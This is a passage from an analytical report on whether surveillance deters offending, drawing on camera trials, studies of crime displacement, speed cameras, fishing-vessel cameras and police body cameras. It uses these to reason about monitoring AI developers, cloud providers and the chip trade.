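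Two operators worked each shift, so each had 73 cameras to watch. Weekly detections fell by between 36% and 47% with each expansion, which is consistent with overload, but overload alone can hardly explain a total fall of 92%. Two people with more screens to choose from should still spot about as many incidents between them as before, unless the new cameras draw their attention to much quieter streets.

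Operators also told researchers that their reports went into the same dispatch queue as emergency calls from the public, and police dealt with the most urgent calls first. Operators routinely saw things that worried them and did not report them. One explained that the people involved would be gone by the time a car arrived. In Oslo, camera operators stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were concentrating on traffickers. A cloud provider's compliance staff could lose interest in the same way if the government never acted on their reports.

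By the year before the trial, the whole system was producing 0.71 enforcement actions a week. That is about one per camera every four years, so an offender could reasonably have ignored the cameras.

In the summer of 2011, researchers and the Newark police tried to fix both problems. They grouped neighbouring cameras into schemes and selected the 38 schemes nearest the centre of the network. They sorted these into 19 pairs with similar levels of violence, disorder and drug activity, and randomly assigned one scheme in each pair to the treatment group.

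The trial ran for 11 weeks, from Wednesday to Saturday between 8 pm and midnight. An additional operator watched only the roughly 32 treatment cameras and radioed incidents straight to a supervisor in the field. Two patrol cars responded only to these reports. The cars were unmarked so that any effect would come from the response and not from the sight of more police. The regular operators watched the control cameras and used the dispatch queue as usual.

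Under the new arrangement, operators reported 74 incidents, compared with four in the same places during the same weeks of the previous year. Officers acted on 64 of the 74, making 39 arrests and conducting 25 record checks or street interviews.

During patrol hours, calls to the police about violent crime also fell, by 48% relative to the control schemes, and calls about disorder fell by 49%. Across the full 24 hours of patrol days, violence fell by 40%. Over the whole 11 weeks, including days without patrols, disorder fell by 41%. There was no effect on drug activity in any of these periods.

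These are large effects for one operator and two cars, and the estimates are probably too high. The researchers calculated that, with only 19 schemes in each group, they had about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. To compensate, they accepted results at the 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%, although all four significant results also met the 5% standard before correction for multiple tests. In a trial this small, only large estimates can reach significance, so the significant ones tend to be larger than the true effects. I wouldn't be surprised if the true reduction in violence were closer to a quarter than a half.

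Oddly, drug activity was the only category that did not fall, even though 55 of the 74 reports concerned drugs and dealers therefore faced the biggest increase in the risk of capture. The researchers suggest that arresting dealers prevented some of the violence and disorder around drug markets. They also note that a dealer's chance of arrest on a given day remains small. Another possibility is that officers who came to deal with drugs acted as sentinels, even if they arrived in unmarked cars.

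The trial cannot separate the effect of the extra operator from that of the extra cars. The operators were also new to the job, and may have been more alert than colleagues who had watched the same streets for years. There was no significant reduction in violence or disorder in the 11 weeks after the trial, which suggests that the deterrent effect ended at about the same time as the extra response.

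A later cost-benefit analysis found the arrangement well worth the money for a city that already had cameras, but largely too expensive once the cost of the cameras was included. The trial has weaknesses, but it is the best direct evidence that response changes what cameras achieve, because the treatment and control areas both had cameras throughout.

### What recordings are worth

No one watches most camera footage live, and its value depends on what investigators can do with it later. British Transport Police, the force that covers Britain's railways, asks a supervisor at the end of each investigation whether CCTV was useful and, if not, why. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analysed 251,195 crimes that the force recorded between 2011 and 2015. Footage was available in 45% of cases and useful in 29%.

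| What happened | Share of crimes |
|---|---|
| No camera covered the location | 29.2% |
| Officers did not request the recording | 20.1% |
| The system overwrote the recording before anyone retrieved it | 2.9% |
| The camera system was faulty | 2.4% |
| Officers viewed the recording, but it did not show the incident | 10.5% |
| The images were too poor | 4.9% |
| Officers requested or retrieved the wrong images | 0.5% |
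| The recording was useful | 29.4% |

Railways have unusually good coverage, with about 30,000 station cameras that the force can view centrally, but gaps in coverage were still the most common reason for failure. Almost as often, in nearly a quarter of cases, officers did not ask for the footage, asked too late or got the wrong images. Some of those omissions were harmless, since an officer who finds drugs in someone's pocket has little need for footage of it. Poor image quality, which better cameras could fix, accounted for only about one case in twenty.

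For most types of crime, police solved a much higher share of cases when they had useful footage. They solved 55.7% of robberies with useful footage and 8.9% of those without it. But supervisors judged usefulness after the investigation, and were presumably more likely to call footage useful if it had helped solve the case. The comparison is therefore partly circular, and Ashby rightly warns against reading it as cause and effect.

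Morgan and Dowling (2019), in *Does CCTV help police solve crime?*, avoided this problem by looking at whether police had requested footage, regardless of whether it helped. They studied crimes on the railways of New South Wales, Australia, leaving out those that police had detected themselves or solved on the day. They matched cases where police requested footage to cases where they didn't, by offence type, severity, location, day and time. Police solved 24.8% of cases with a request and 21.0% of those without, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The difference was 4.5 points when the railway supplied the footage.

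Matching cannot remove every bias. Detectives may request footage in cases they are already working hard on, which would overstate the benefit, or in cases where they have nothing else, which would understate it. Still, 4.5 points is a more believable estimate than the 47-point gap for British robberies. *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?* surveyed 146 officers who had requested footage from the same network, and two-thirds said they could use it as they had intended. If all the benefit came from those cases, useful footage would raise the chance of solving a crime by about 7 points.

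Recordings help detectives, but they hardly change an offender's chance of being caught. Police requested footage in only 27% of cases, so recordings raised the overall share of crimes solved by about one percentage point. Nagin describes an American survey in which young men thought their chance of going to jail for car theft was 5.2 points higher once they were legally adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less. A one-point change that offenders could not observe is unlikely to deter them more.

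Results were worse where cameras were sparser. Morgan and Dowling report that detectives in San Francisco made 120 requests for street-camera footage over three years, six of which led to charges. Live monitoring without a dedicated response also had weak results. In an Australian study, camera operators observed 181 incidents that ended in 51 arrests, but only seven were directly due to the cameras. In many of the others, police were already on the scene.

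Cameras can prevent crime even where their footage is less useful for solving it. Car parks have the largest falls in crime after cameras go up, but in Ashby's data, footage from railway car parks was less likely to be useful than footage from anywhere else on the network. A driver who leaves a car all day often cannot say when the theft happened, so an officer may have to search many hours of recordings. Would-be thieves probably don't know this. Chip smuggling poses a similar problem, because an exporter may not discover for months that a shipment was diverted. Investigators will then have long records to search, and the chips will be harder to trace.

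### Speed cameras

Speed cameras remove almost all of this investigative work. The monitoring is passive in the sense that nobody watches the images live, but the camera measures the offence, the number plate identifies the registered keeper, and a penalty notice goes out by post. No one has to notice the offence or decide whether to send a patrol car.

According to the College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, which summarises a meta-analysis of 51 studies, the share of vehicles speeding was 52% lower at sites with cameras than at sites without them. Collisions were 19% lower, and severe or fatal collisions were 21% lower. Average speed was only 7% lower, presumably because many speeding drivers had not been far above the limit.

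Results vary widely around those averages. An earlier review of 35 studies found reductions in the share of speeding vehicles ranging from 14% to 65%, and its authors considered the studies too different to average. A newer review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* by Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026), covers 94 studies of driving speed and discusses problems in how researchers have measured the effect, including the many other things that influence how fast people drive. It is therefore uncertain how much speed cameras help, though there is little doubt that they do.

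Wider coverage seems to help. A fixed camera measures speed at one point, so drivers who know where it is can brake and then speed up again. Average-speed checks time each vehicle between two points, so braking briefly doesn't help. *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, links average-speed checks to 30% fewer crashes and 56% fewer serious and fatal ones, compared with 19% and 21% for camera enforcement in general. The two sets of figures come from separate meta-analyses, and the roads studied may also have differed.

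Uncertainty about where the cameras are may work in a similar way. Officials in Montgomery County, Maryland, periodically moved cameras to different spots on the same road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2025) credits the cameras with a 39% reduction in the likelihood of incapacitating or fatal injuries after this change.

An automatic penalty is not enough reason to expect similar results from other kinds of monitoring. Speeding is easy to deter because drivers gain so little from it. Driving five miles at 60 miles an hour instead of 50 saves one minute, and even a modest fine outweighs that. Most drivers also have a registered vehicle, a fixed address and a licence they want to keep. But someone reselling restricted chips may stand to make millions, and can put a disposable company's name on the paperwork.

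### From a record to a consequence

Speed cameras and the Newark trial have little in common technically, but in both cases an image led to a consequence without anyone having to open an investigation. In Newark, officers in two patrol cars with no other duties responded to what the cameras showed. Speed camera fines are printed automatically using a database. When an image is only added to a queue or an archive, the consequence depends on several busy people each deciding that the case is worth their time, and in most cases one of them decides that it isn't.

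Automation helps only with offences defined by a clear rule, such as exceeding a speed limit or renting more chips than a customer is allowed. Deciding whether a biology question is part of a weapons project takes judgment, and automatic penalties would punish many innocent users. For such offences, it is better to follow Newark's model and send a small number of well-chosen alerts to someone who is free to act on them.

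Records can be useful even when they don't deter. Ashby points out that footage can clear a suspect or expose a false report, and a record of past diversions could justify refusing a buyer's next licence. But an agency that wants deterrence has to know how often an offence leads to a consequence, and it can't learn this from its own files, because they leave out every offence it missed. It could estimate the rate by staging offences. Testers could submit false identity documents to a cloud provider or misreport a chip's location, then record how many attempts brought a response and how long each response took.

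## Does crime move elsewhere when a place is watched?

Guarding a place seldom drives all of its crime elsewhere. Researchers who look for displacement usually find none, but they have mostly looked in the next few streets. Two studies that covered wider areas, one of police patrols in Bogotá and one of car trackers in Mexico, found signs that some crime had moved, though the evidence in both is less clear than the headline figures suggest.

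### What researchers can see

Suppose a town puts cameras on a shopping street where thieves steal bicycles in the afternoon. The thieves could move to a different street, come back after dark, steal scooters instead, wear hoods, or switch to shoplifting. Criminologists call these displacement by place, time, target, method and offence. Some add a sixth form, in which new thieves replace those who have stopped or gone to prison. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, calls this offender replacement and treats it separately, because displacement means that the same offender changes something to keep offending. Replacement can still undo the benefit of an arrest, for instance when a drug dealer goes to prison and another takes over because the demand remains.

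Displacement by place is the easiest form to measure. Researchers draw a buffer around the watched area, often only a block or two wide, and count crimes there as well as in a control area further away. With T, B and C for the number of crimes in the target area, the buffer and the control area, and 0 and 1 for before and after, they can calculate

displacement quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

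If crimes fall from 200 to 160 in the target area, rise from 300 to 310 in the buffer and stay at 1,000 in the control area, the quotient is 0.01 / −0.04, or −0.25. This means that the rise in the buffer offsets a quarter of the fall in the target area. At −1, it would offset the whole fall. A positive quotient means that crime fell in the buffer too, which is called diffusion of benefits.

Those ten extra crimes are hard to distinguish from chance in a buffer that has 300. If they were spread across a city with 20,000 crimes a year, they would be a rise of 0.05%, which nobody would detect. Some might move to the control area and make the cameras look more effective than they were, because the watched area would be compared with a place where crime had risen.

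Searching nearby is still reasonable, because offenders know the streets around their homes, workplaces and friends' houses, and unfamiliar places involve more effort and risk. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* therefore predicts that displacement is most likely near the original site and becomes less likely with distance. It also notes that some displacement is undetectable. Offenders may move to a jurisdiction that provides no data, or switch to internet fraud, which is harder to detect, or to shoplifting, which shops rarely report.

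### The reassuring evidence

The most widely used count comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). It started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Of these, 102 tested for displacement or diffusion, usually in several ways, which gave 574 observations. About 26% of the observations showed signs of displacement and 27% showed signs of diffusion.

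| What changes | Observations | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

On these figures, a scheme is about as likely to help its surroundings as to harm them. But that balance depends on the observations about place. In the 300 observations about other forms of displacement and diffusion, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%, and displacement was more common than diffusion for every form. If a thief starts avoiding a whole neighbourhood, that adds to the evidence for diffusion by place, even if he now commits a different offence somewhere else.

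The count also gives weak and strong evidence equal weight, so an evaluation with too few crimes to detect displacement counts as much as a large, thorough one that found none. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident judgement, and a few reported an effect without giving any data.

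A rate of 26% doesn't mean that 26% of crimes move. Only 13 of the evaluations had the data to compare displacement with the original gain. Where crime did move in those 13, the displacement was smaller than the gain on average. Older reviews fit this pattern. In a review of 33 studies, 91% found little or no displacement. In another review, of 55 studies, 40% found none, so the other 60% presumably found some. The evidence therefore supports the claim that displacement is usually partial better than the claim that it usually doesn't happen.

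The results for cameras are more favourable still. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places*, 50 of the evaluations reviewed by Piza and colleagues tested for displacement. Six found it and 15 found that the benefits spread to nearby areas, which leaves at least 29 that found neither. Some of the 15 may be too optimistic. When the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, studied cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington, its maps suggested that the benefits had spread. *Measuring Potential Diffusion of Benefits and Crime Displacement Near Public Surveillance Systems* (2011) reports that this effect disappeared in a more rigorous analysis, which also found no displacement to nearby areas.

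In the Newark control-room trial, violence during patrol hours also fell in the surrounding blocks (a quotient of 0.46), but disorder rose there by slightly more than it fell in front of the cameras (−1.09). Over the full 11 weeks, disorder fell in the surrounding blocks too, and by more than in front of the cameras (1.34), so the trial is inconclusive about displacement.

### Bogotá's 1,919 streets

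The largest experiment on whether crime moves elsewhere tested police patrols and street maintenance, not cameras. It is still relevant because patrols raise the risk of capture at a known place, as actively monitored cameras are supposed to do.

In 2016, the city of Bogotá and a team of researchers selected 1,919 streets with crime problems, counting each stretch between two intersections as a street. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*) randomly assigned these streets to extra patrols, better municipal services (mainly repairing lights and clearing rubbish), both, or neither. For eight months, 756 streets received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the 92 minutes that control streets got. Another 126 received only the services, and 75 of the patrolled streets received both. The city hired no extra officers. Arrests on the patrolled streets did not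 rise, so any effect on crime had to come from offenders staying away.

Reported crime fell by 13% with extra patrols and by 18% with services, although either result could easily be due to chance. Together, that is about 100 fewer crimes. On streets within 250 metres of a patrolled street, crime rose by about one offence for every 60 streets. There were 52,095 such streets, so this adds up to about 870 crimes. With the smaller effect of services included, the best estimate is that the programme increased crime in the city by about 800 offences, or 2%. Property crime rose by 990 offences and violent crime fell by 177.

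Displacement can hardly explain the whole rise in crime nearby. Taken literally, the estimates mean that nine crimes appeared nearby for every one that disappeared from the treated streets. Displaced crimes cannot outnumber the crimes that disappeared, unless thieves who move to less lucrative streets have to steal more often to earn the same amount. Either the true fall on the treated streets was larger than estimated, or the true rise nearby was smaller.

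Chance alone would produce an estimated rise that large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). The result also depends on how the researchers defined exposure. In the main analysis, a street counted as exposed if any street within 250 metres was patrolled. When they instead counted the patrolled streets within that distance, the estimated rise disappeared. Two other measures, which gave more weight to closer streets, again produced estimates of a rise, but neither was statistically significant.

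Blattman and colleagues emphasise their conclusion that the programme did not reduce the city's total crime by more than 2–3%. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the published version, puts the limit at 2%. This is less damaging to the programme than it sounds, because the 882 treated streets accounted for little of the city's crime. At the average for control streets, they would have had about 655 crimes between them, so abolishing crime there and displacing none of it would have reduced the city's total by only about 1.6%. The limit is therefore evidence against a large diffusion of benefits, which earlier research had led the city to expect, but it is very weak evidence on whether crime moved.

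Those earlier findings may be less certain than they appear. The typical study of concentrated patrols had fewer than 30 treated places, and some looked for spillover only one or two blocks away. Yet in one review, eight of the 13 spillover estimates had p-values below 0.001. The Bogotá study never reached that precision, even with nearly 2,000 streets. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many of the earlier studies ignored the influences that neighbouring places share, which makes chance results look significant. When they analysed the Bogotá data with the same mistake, displacement seemed much larger and highly significant, so the mistake can evidently exaggerate displacement as well as diffusion.

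The 75 streets with both treatments did much better. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published article, reports that recorded crime there fell by 45.6%. Stronger guarding may have a more than proportional effect, but this estimate is based on few streets. In the 2019 analysis, a similar result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers did not adjust for earlier crime levels.

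#### Motive and moment

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. A thief deterred on one street still needs money and may steal on another. Someone who avoids a fight outside a bar because a police officer is there will rarely go to another bar to start it. If they are right, watching a place could prevent a violent crime for good but only relocate a theft.

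The idea is plausible, but the evidence from Bogotá provides only modest support for it. Neither the rise in property crime nor the fall in violent crime was statistically significant by itself, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.07 in the main analysis. The fall in violence on patrolled streets was just significant, but not under the other ways of measuring spillovers. The researchers offered the explanation as "one interpretation" in 2019. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions it, but still includes the displacement of property crime.

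Some other evidence supports this. *Saturation foot patrol in a high violence area*, a separate study from Newark, found that murders, shootings and serious assaults fell where officers patrolled on foot, but a good deal of robbery moved to other times and places. Robbery is violent, but people usually commit it for money, so whether a crime moves may depend more on its purpose than on whether it is violent. Blattman and colleagues also cite research from Mexico in which drug traffickers responded to a crackdown by moving to neighbouring municipalities.

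### The hidden car tracker

Two studies of the same anti-theft device, LoJack, show how strongly displacement depends on what offenders know. LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards, hidden in one of many possible places in a car. It starts transmitting only when activated remotely after the owner reports a theft, and trackers then follow the signal to the car.

In the United States, where LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986, police did the tracking with specially equipped cars and helicopters. They recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars in general, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles, the signals also led police to 53 "chop shops", where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the parts.

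Thieves in the United States could not tell from the outside whether a car had a LoJack tracking device, so stealing any car carried some risk. If 2% of cars have the device, a thief who steals one car will probably get away with it. But a professional who steals 50 has a 64% chance of taking at least one that leads the police to him (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Since he can't pick out the cars without the device, he can reduce that risk only by stealing fewer cars.

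Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to different offences. Boston's raw car theft rate fell by half after LoJack arrived, but LoJack was surely not the only influence on it.

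Most of the benefit of LoJack went to people who had not paid for it. A thief was just as likely to take a car with LoJack as one without, so the buyer gained only from getting the car back sooner and in better condition. That gain was less than 10% of the total benefit to society. Ayres and Levitt conclude that far too few people would buy the device without a larger subsidy.

#### Publicly known models in Mexico

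In Mexico, the transmitter was just as well hidden, but it was public knowledge which cars had it. Ford signed an exclusive agreement and installed LoJack free of charge in new cars of certain models in certain states. The programme began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001, and by 2003 it covered nine models in four states, which contained the country's two largest urban areas. Ford's distributors advertised each new model in the programme, so thieves could identify the protected cars by their model.

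Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, which gave the model, year and state of each stolen car. He compared the risk of theft for each group of cars before and after the programme began, allowing for each state's trend. Insurers recorded a theft even if LoJack later recovered the car, so a fall in the count means thieves took fewer cars.

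| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | 119 fewer (48% fall) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | 22 more (52% rise) |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | 298 fewer, not significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | 42 more, not significant |

Thieves took 119 fewer protected cars a year and 22 more unprotected cars of the same models in other states. Displacement offset about 18% of the gain, leaving a net reduction of 97 thefts a year. Thefts in the other states rose 52%, but from a small number.

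The displaced thefts were concentrated in the nearest states, up to about 320 kilometres away, where the theft risk for these models rose by 156%. The risk did not clearly change further away. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks much of the demand came from the market in stolen parts. A dealer who needs parts for a Windstar can rarely use those from another make, so thieves had to find the same model somewhere else.

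The 82% figure assumes that no thefts moved to other models, which is hard to establish because there were so many other cars that a modest shift would be hard to detect. For other models in the LoJack states, the published standard error gives a 95% interval from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more, and an increase of 165 would cancel the whole gain. The best estimate is a fall, so complete displacement is unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out. Convictions for theft in general also rose by about 10% in LoJack states, though the rise was not statistically significant. It could mean either that police caught more car thieves or that some thieves had turned to stealing other things.

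Owners had to pay about $100 to renew the tracking service after the first year, and only 60% did so. Thieves could not see who had renewed. The reduction in theft risk was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second, so most of the deterrent effect remained even though 40% of the cars no longer had the service. Perhaps thieves did not know that owners had to renew, or perhaps a 60% chance of being tracked was still enough to deter them.

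The obvious explanation for the contrast between the American and Mexican studies is that Mexican thieves could tell which cars were safe to steal, while American thieves had to treat every car as a risk. This may not account for all of the contrast, because the studies used different methods in countries with very different police forces.

### When to expect displacement

The simple model of deterrence introduced earlier can be extended to someone who has given up on one target and is considering another. That person will move if

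G₂ − M > perceived p₂ × S

where G₂ is the gain from the next-best target, M is the cost of switching to it, p₂ is the chance of getting caught there and S is the penalty, as before. Otherwise, the person stops offending, at least for now. Displacement is likely when the motive is strong and lasting, moving is cheap, close substitutes exist and the gaps in coverage are easy to see.

An offender's motive affects how much the next-best target is worth to them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement from career criminals and people with an addiction than from opportunists. But people who commit crimes for money are not always strongly motivated. There was little evidence that women working in a London street prostitution market moved elsewhere after street closures and intensive policing. Many had seen the work as an easy way to make money and gave it up when it became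 harder and riskier.

Switching can require offenders to travel, learn new skills and find new contacts. Drug dealers may also face violence if they move into a rival's territory. Even a determined offender needs time to find new targets and commits fewer crimes in the meantime, so watching a place can usefully delay crime even if all of it eventually moves elsewhere. These obstacles are mostly local and physical, so they would do much less to hold back a customer who can open an account with another cloud provider in an afternoon.

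A substitute also has to meet the same demand. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street market for marijuana, none of its dealers turned up at the other drug market where some people claimed the trade had moved. That market was smaller and sold heroin. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no sign that offenders had switched to the crimes researchers considered likely substitutes. In Mexico, by contrast, car thieves could find an identical car in the next state.

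Offenders see less risk in moving elsewhere when they can tell which places are unwatched. In an Indian experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes. The Bogotá researchers suggest that police could change the streets they target from month to month, or cover clusters of neighbouring streets so that the nearest alternative is further away. Either change would make it harder for offenders to exploit the boundary between watched and unwatched streets. American car thieves had a lasting motive, could move around easily and had plenty of similar cars to choose from, but they could not tell which cars were unprotected, and car theft fell.

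## Do organisations respond to cameras as street offenders do?

The offenders discussed so far have mostly been thieves, drug dealers and people who start fights, and a reader could fairly object that AI developers and governments are very different. An AI developer has a known name and address, plans years ahead, takes legal advice, owns buildings it cannot move, and may stand to gain billions. Some of these differences should make monitoring work better, and others worse. Researchers have tested cameras on fishing crews and police officers, who are closer to AI developers because the watcher knows who they are. Cameras greatly changed what skippers reported, but they have had no consistent effect on how police officers behave.

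### Easier to catch, harder to punish

Attribution, the third link in the chain set out earlier, often fails on the street because the camera films a stranger whose face is hidden, but this is rarely a problem with a declared data centre, whose owner is named on the planning application. A company also can't move a large computing site to avoid monitoring as easily as a thief can walk to the next street. Big projects involve many employees, any of whom might disclose a violation.

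Planning and legal advice make companies harder to deter in some ways and easier in others. A company's lawyers will try to work out the real chance of getting caught, so a bluff that deters shoplifters probably won't deter the company. But the lawyers will notice a real improvement in detection without first seeing someone they know arrested. They will also look for the exact point at which the rule stops applying.

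Large stakes clearly weaken deterrence. If a company expects to gain $1 billion from breaking a rule and sees a 90% chance of getting caught, only a penalty worth more than $1.1 billion will deter it. The executives who make the decision may have left by the time the company pays. No court can make a government pay, so the penalty is whatever other governments are willing to do. Unlike street offenders, organisations can also bargain over the monitoring itself, because regulators usually consult the industries they regulate.

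So an organisation is easier to catch than a street offender but harder to punish. If that is right, cameras should work well where compliance is easy, as it often is when the rule only requires an honest report, and badly where the project exists to do what the rule forbids.

### What skippers reported once they had cameras

New Zealand's commercial skippers must report what they catch, what they throw back, and any seabird or dolphin they capture by accident. For years these reports could rarely be checked, because human observers often covered less than 5% of the fishing by small inshore boats. The government began phasing in compulsory cameras in August 2023, and 219 units were at sea by mid-2025, according to Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*. England will also require cameras on large vessels, as Heath (2026) reports in *England to require cameras on large fishing vessels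 to protect marine life*.

Bolger (2024) describes the system in *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels*, a briefing for the fisheries minister. Each boat carries two to four cameras and a server, which sends the footage over the mobile network to secure storage. Software matches the footage to the skipper's electronic logbook. Reviewers watch a sample, record what they see and compare it with the logbook.

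By February 2024, skippers with cameras were reporting 3.7 times as many albatross interactions as in the years since 2018, 2.5 times as many dolphin captures and 30% more discarded fish. Reviewers had watched about 2,100 of nearly 6,500 fishing events (single hauls of a net or line) and had referred only 41 of those they watched (1.9%) to compliance staff.

Some of these multiples are shaky. The dolphin figure was 2.5 in February 2024 and about seven by April, according to RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). A year later it was 6.1, and an official called the change sustained in the Otago Daily Times article *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. A figure that nearly triples in two months probably rests on very few dolphins. Seafood New Zealand raises a similar objection to a reported 950% rise in discards, which it says amounts to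 about one fish per event. The ministry's own weights for kingfish support this. Trawlers with cameras reported discarding 7.7 kilograms per event, which implies they had previously reported about 0.8.

Reported discards of snapper from set nets rose 250-fold, to 1.3 kilograms per event. That implies an earlier average of about five grams, which means almost nobody had been reporting any discards.

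The national rollout also has no control group. Parliament tightened the rules on discarding in 2022, which could have changed reporting by itself, and the first figures covered only part of a year. An earlier trial is a better test because some boats went without cameras.

#### The snapper trial

Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, studied boats that fish for snapper with long lines of baited hooks off northern New Zealand. Nine vessels carried cameras voluntarily between 2016 and 2018, and 32 others in the same fishery did not. The table covers fishing without a human observer on board.

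| Vessels | Seabirds reported before the trial | Per 1,000 hooks | Seabirds reported during the trial | Per 1,000 hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the camera trial | 126 | 0.0044 | 74 | 0.0089 |
| Not in the trial | 103 | 0.0023 | 18 | 0.0015 |

Reports doubled on the boats with cameras and fell by a third on the others. The relative effect size that criminologists use for street cameras would be about 3 here, but a higher figure means more reporting, not less crime. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham also fitted models that allowed for season, year, location and differences between vessels, and these gave smaller effects. Cameras multiplied reports by 1.6 in the model of the trial boats alone (95% interval 0.9 to 2.9) and by 2.2 in the model of the whole fleet (1.4 to 3.8). Reporting therefore very probably rose, but it is uncertain by how much.

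Trips with a human observer on board suggest that the trial boats caught birds at about the same rate before and during the trial. On those trips, they reported 0.0106 birds per 1,000 hooks before the trial and 0.0098 during it. On unobserved trips, the rate they reported rose from less than half of this to nearly the same level. We would expect this if skippers had started reporting more honestly, although the observed trips involved only 16 birds in total.

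Five boats in the trial also fished for bluenose. In the seven years before the trial, they set about three million hooks without an observer and reported no seabirds. During the trial, they reported 26 birds on 664,000 hooks. At that rate, they would have caught about 120 in the earlier period. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham left bluenose out of their modelling because captures were so sporadic, but the earlier zero is hard to believe.

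The trial counted every trip with a camera installed, whether or not the camera was recording or anyone reviewed the footage. *Protected species capture interactions* (2023), a later comparison of monitoring methods, also found that skippers' reports agreed reasonably well with independent estimates when a camera was on board but nobody had assessed the video. In an Australian tuna fishery, reported seabird captures rose ninefold after cameras were introduced.

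The boats in the snapper trial were volunteers, and they seem to have under-reported less than other boats. Before the trial, having an observer on board multiplied reports by about 1.7 on the boats that later joined and by about 13 on the others. Both estimates are imprecise, and the other boats may have carried observers in places with more birds. But if the gap is even roughly right, compulsory cameras should change reporting more than voluntary ones.

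### Why a few checks can be enough

A skipper who catches an albatross can report it or leave it out of the log. Reporting it has some cost, H, in bad publicity or the risk of tighter rules. Reporting is still the better choice if

q × d × S > H

where q is the chance that a reviewer watches that event, d is the chance that the reviewer notices the bird, and S is what it costs the skipper if the ministry discovers a false log. Reviewers watched about 30% of events. If they notice nine birds in ten, an omission has a 27% chance of coming to light, and honesty pays as long as S is about four times H. A skipper who leaves out ten birds on separate occasions has a 96% chance of getting caught at least once, provided that reviewers choose events at random.

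These odds are far worse than most street offenders face. On the railways of New South Wales, recordings raised the share of crimes police solved by about one percentage point. The fisheries ministry does better mainly because it starts with a statement from a known person about a known haul. The reviewer only has to show that the log and the footage disagree, without searching for a suspect or proving that the skipper did anything wrong to the bird.

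The low referral rate is therefore compatible with a large effect on behaviour, but it does not prove one, because reviewers may also miss violations. In *Identification of seabirds following review of footage from cameras*, Bell and Bell (2026) gave 492 clips to seabird experts, who identified the species in 97% of them. The ministry's own reviewers had identified it in 41%. They had still noticed the birds, but the species matters because a missing black petrel is much more serious than a missing gull.

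The cameras mostly made reporting more honest. The steady rate on observed trips suggests that the snapper boats went on catching about as many seabirds as before. Better data may later help managers reduce the number of birds killed, for instance by warning boats away from places where others have just caught seabirds, which New Zealand has tried.

How reviewers choose footage affects whether skippers have a reason to report honestly. Seafood New Zealand says reviewers concentrate on trips with protected species and on high-risk areas, and add some random checks. If they learn about the protected species from the skipper's own log, an honest report attracts scrutiny that the skipper could have avoided by leaving the species out. Only checks that don't depend on the log can deter a dishonest skipper. An AI inspectorate that examined only the largest declared training runs would similarly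 let developers avoid scrutiny by understating a run's size or not declaring it.

### Police officers with cameras

Police officers are also identified professionals with legal advice, and the results for body-worn cameras are much less encouraging. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) summarises a systematic review of 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network. The reviewers found no clear or consistent effect on officers' use of force or on arrests, and no significant change in assaults on officers. Complaints against the police fell, but this could mean that officers behaved better or merely that people became less willing to complain.

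*Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2020), a broader review of 70 studies, reaches much the same conclusion about officers' behaviour, even though officers and the public generally support the cameras. Pooled results from five studies of street stops also showed no significant effect, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of research on crime programmes.

Cameras may have had effects in some police forces, but the lack of consistent effects counts against the idea that people behave differently simply because a camera can identify them. An officer's employer usually knows who attended an incident anyway, so the camera does little to identify who was there. It does add evidence, but in most forces nobody looks at the footage unless there is a complaint or a prosecution. In New Zealand, by contrast, reviewers routinely check skippers' logs against footage.

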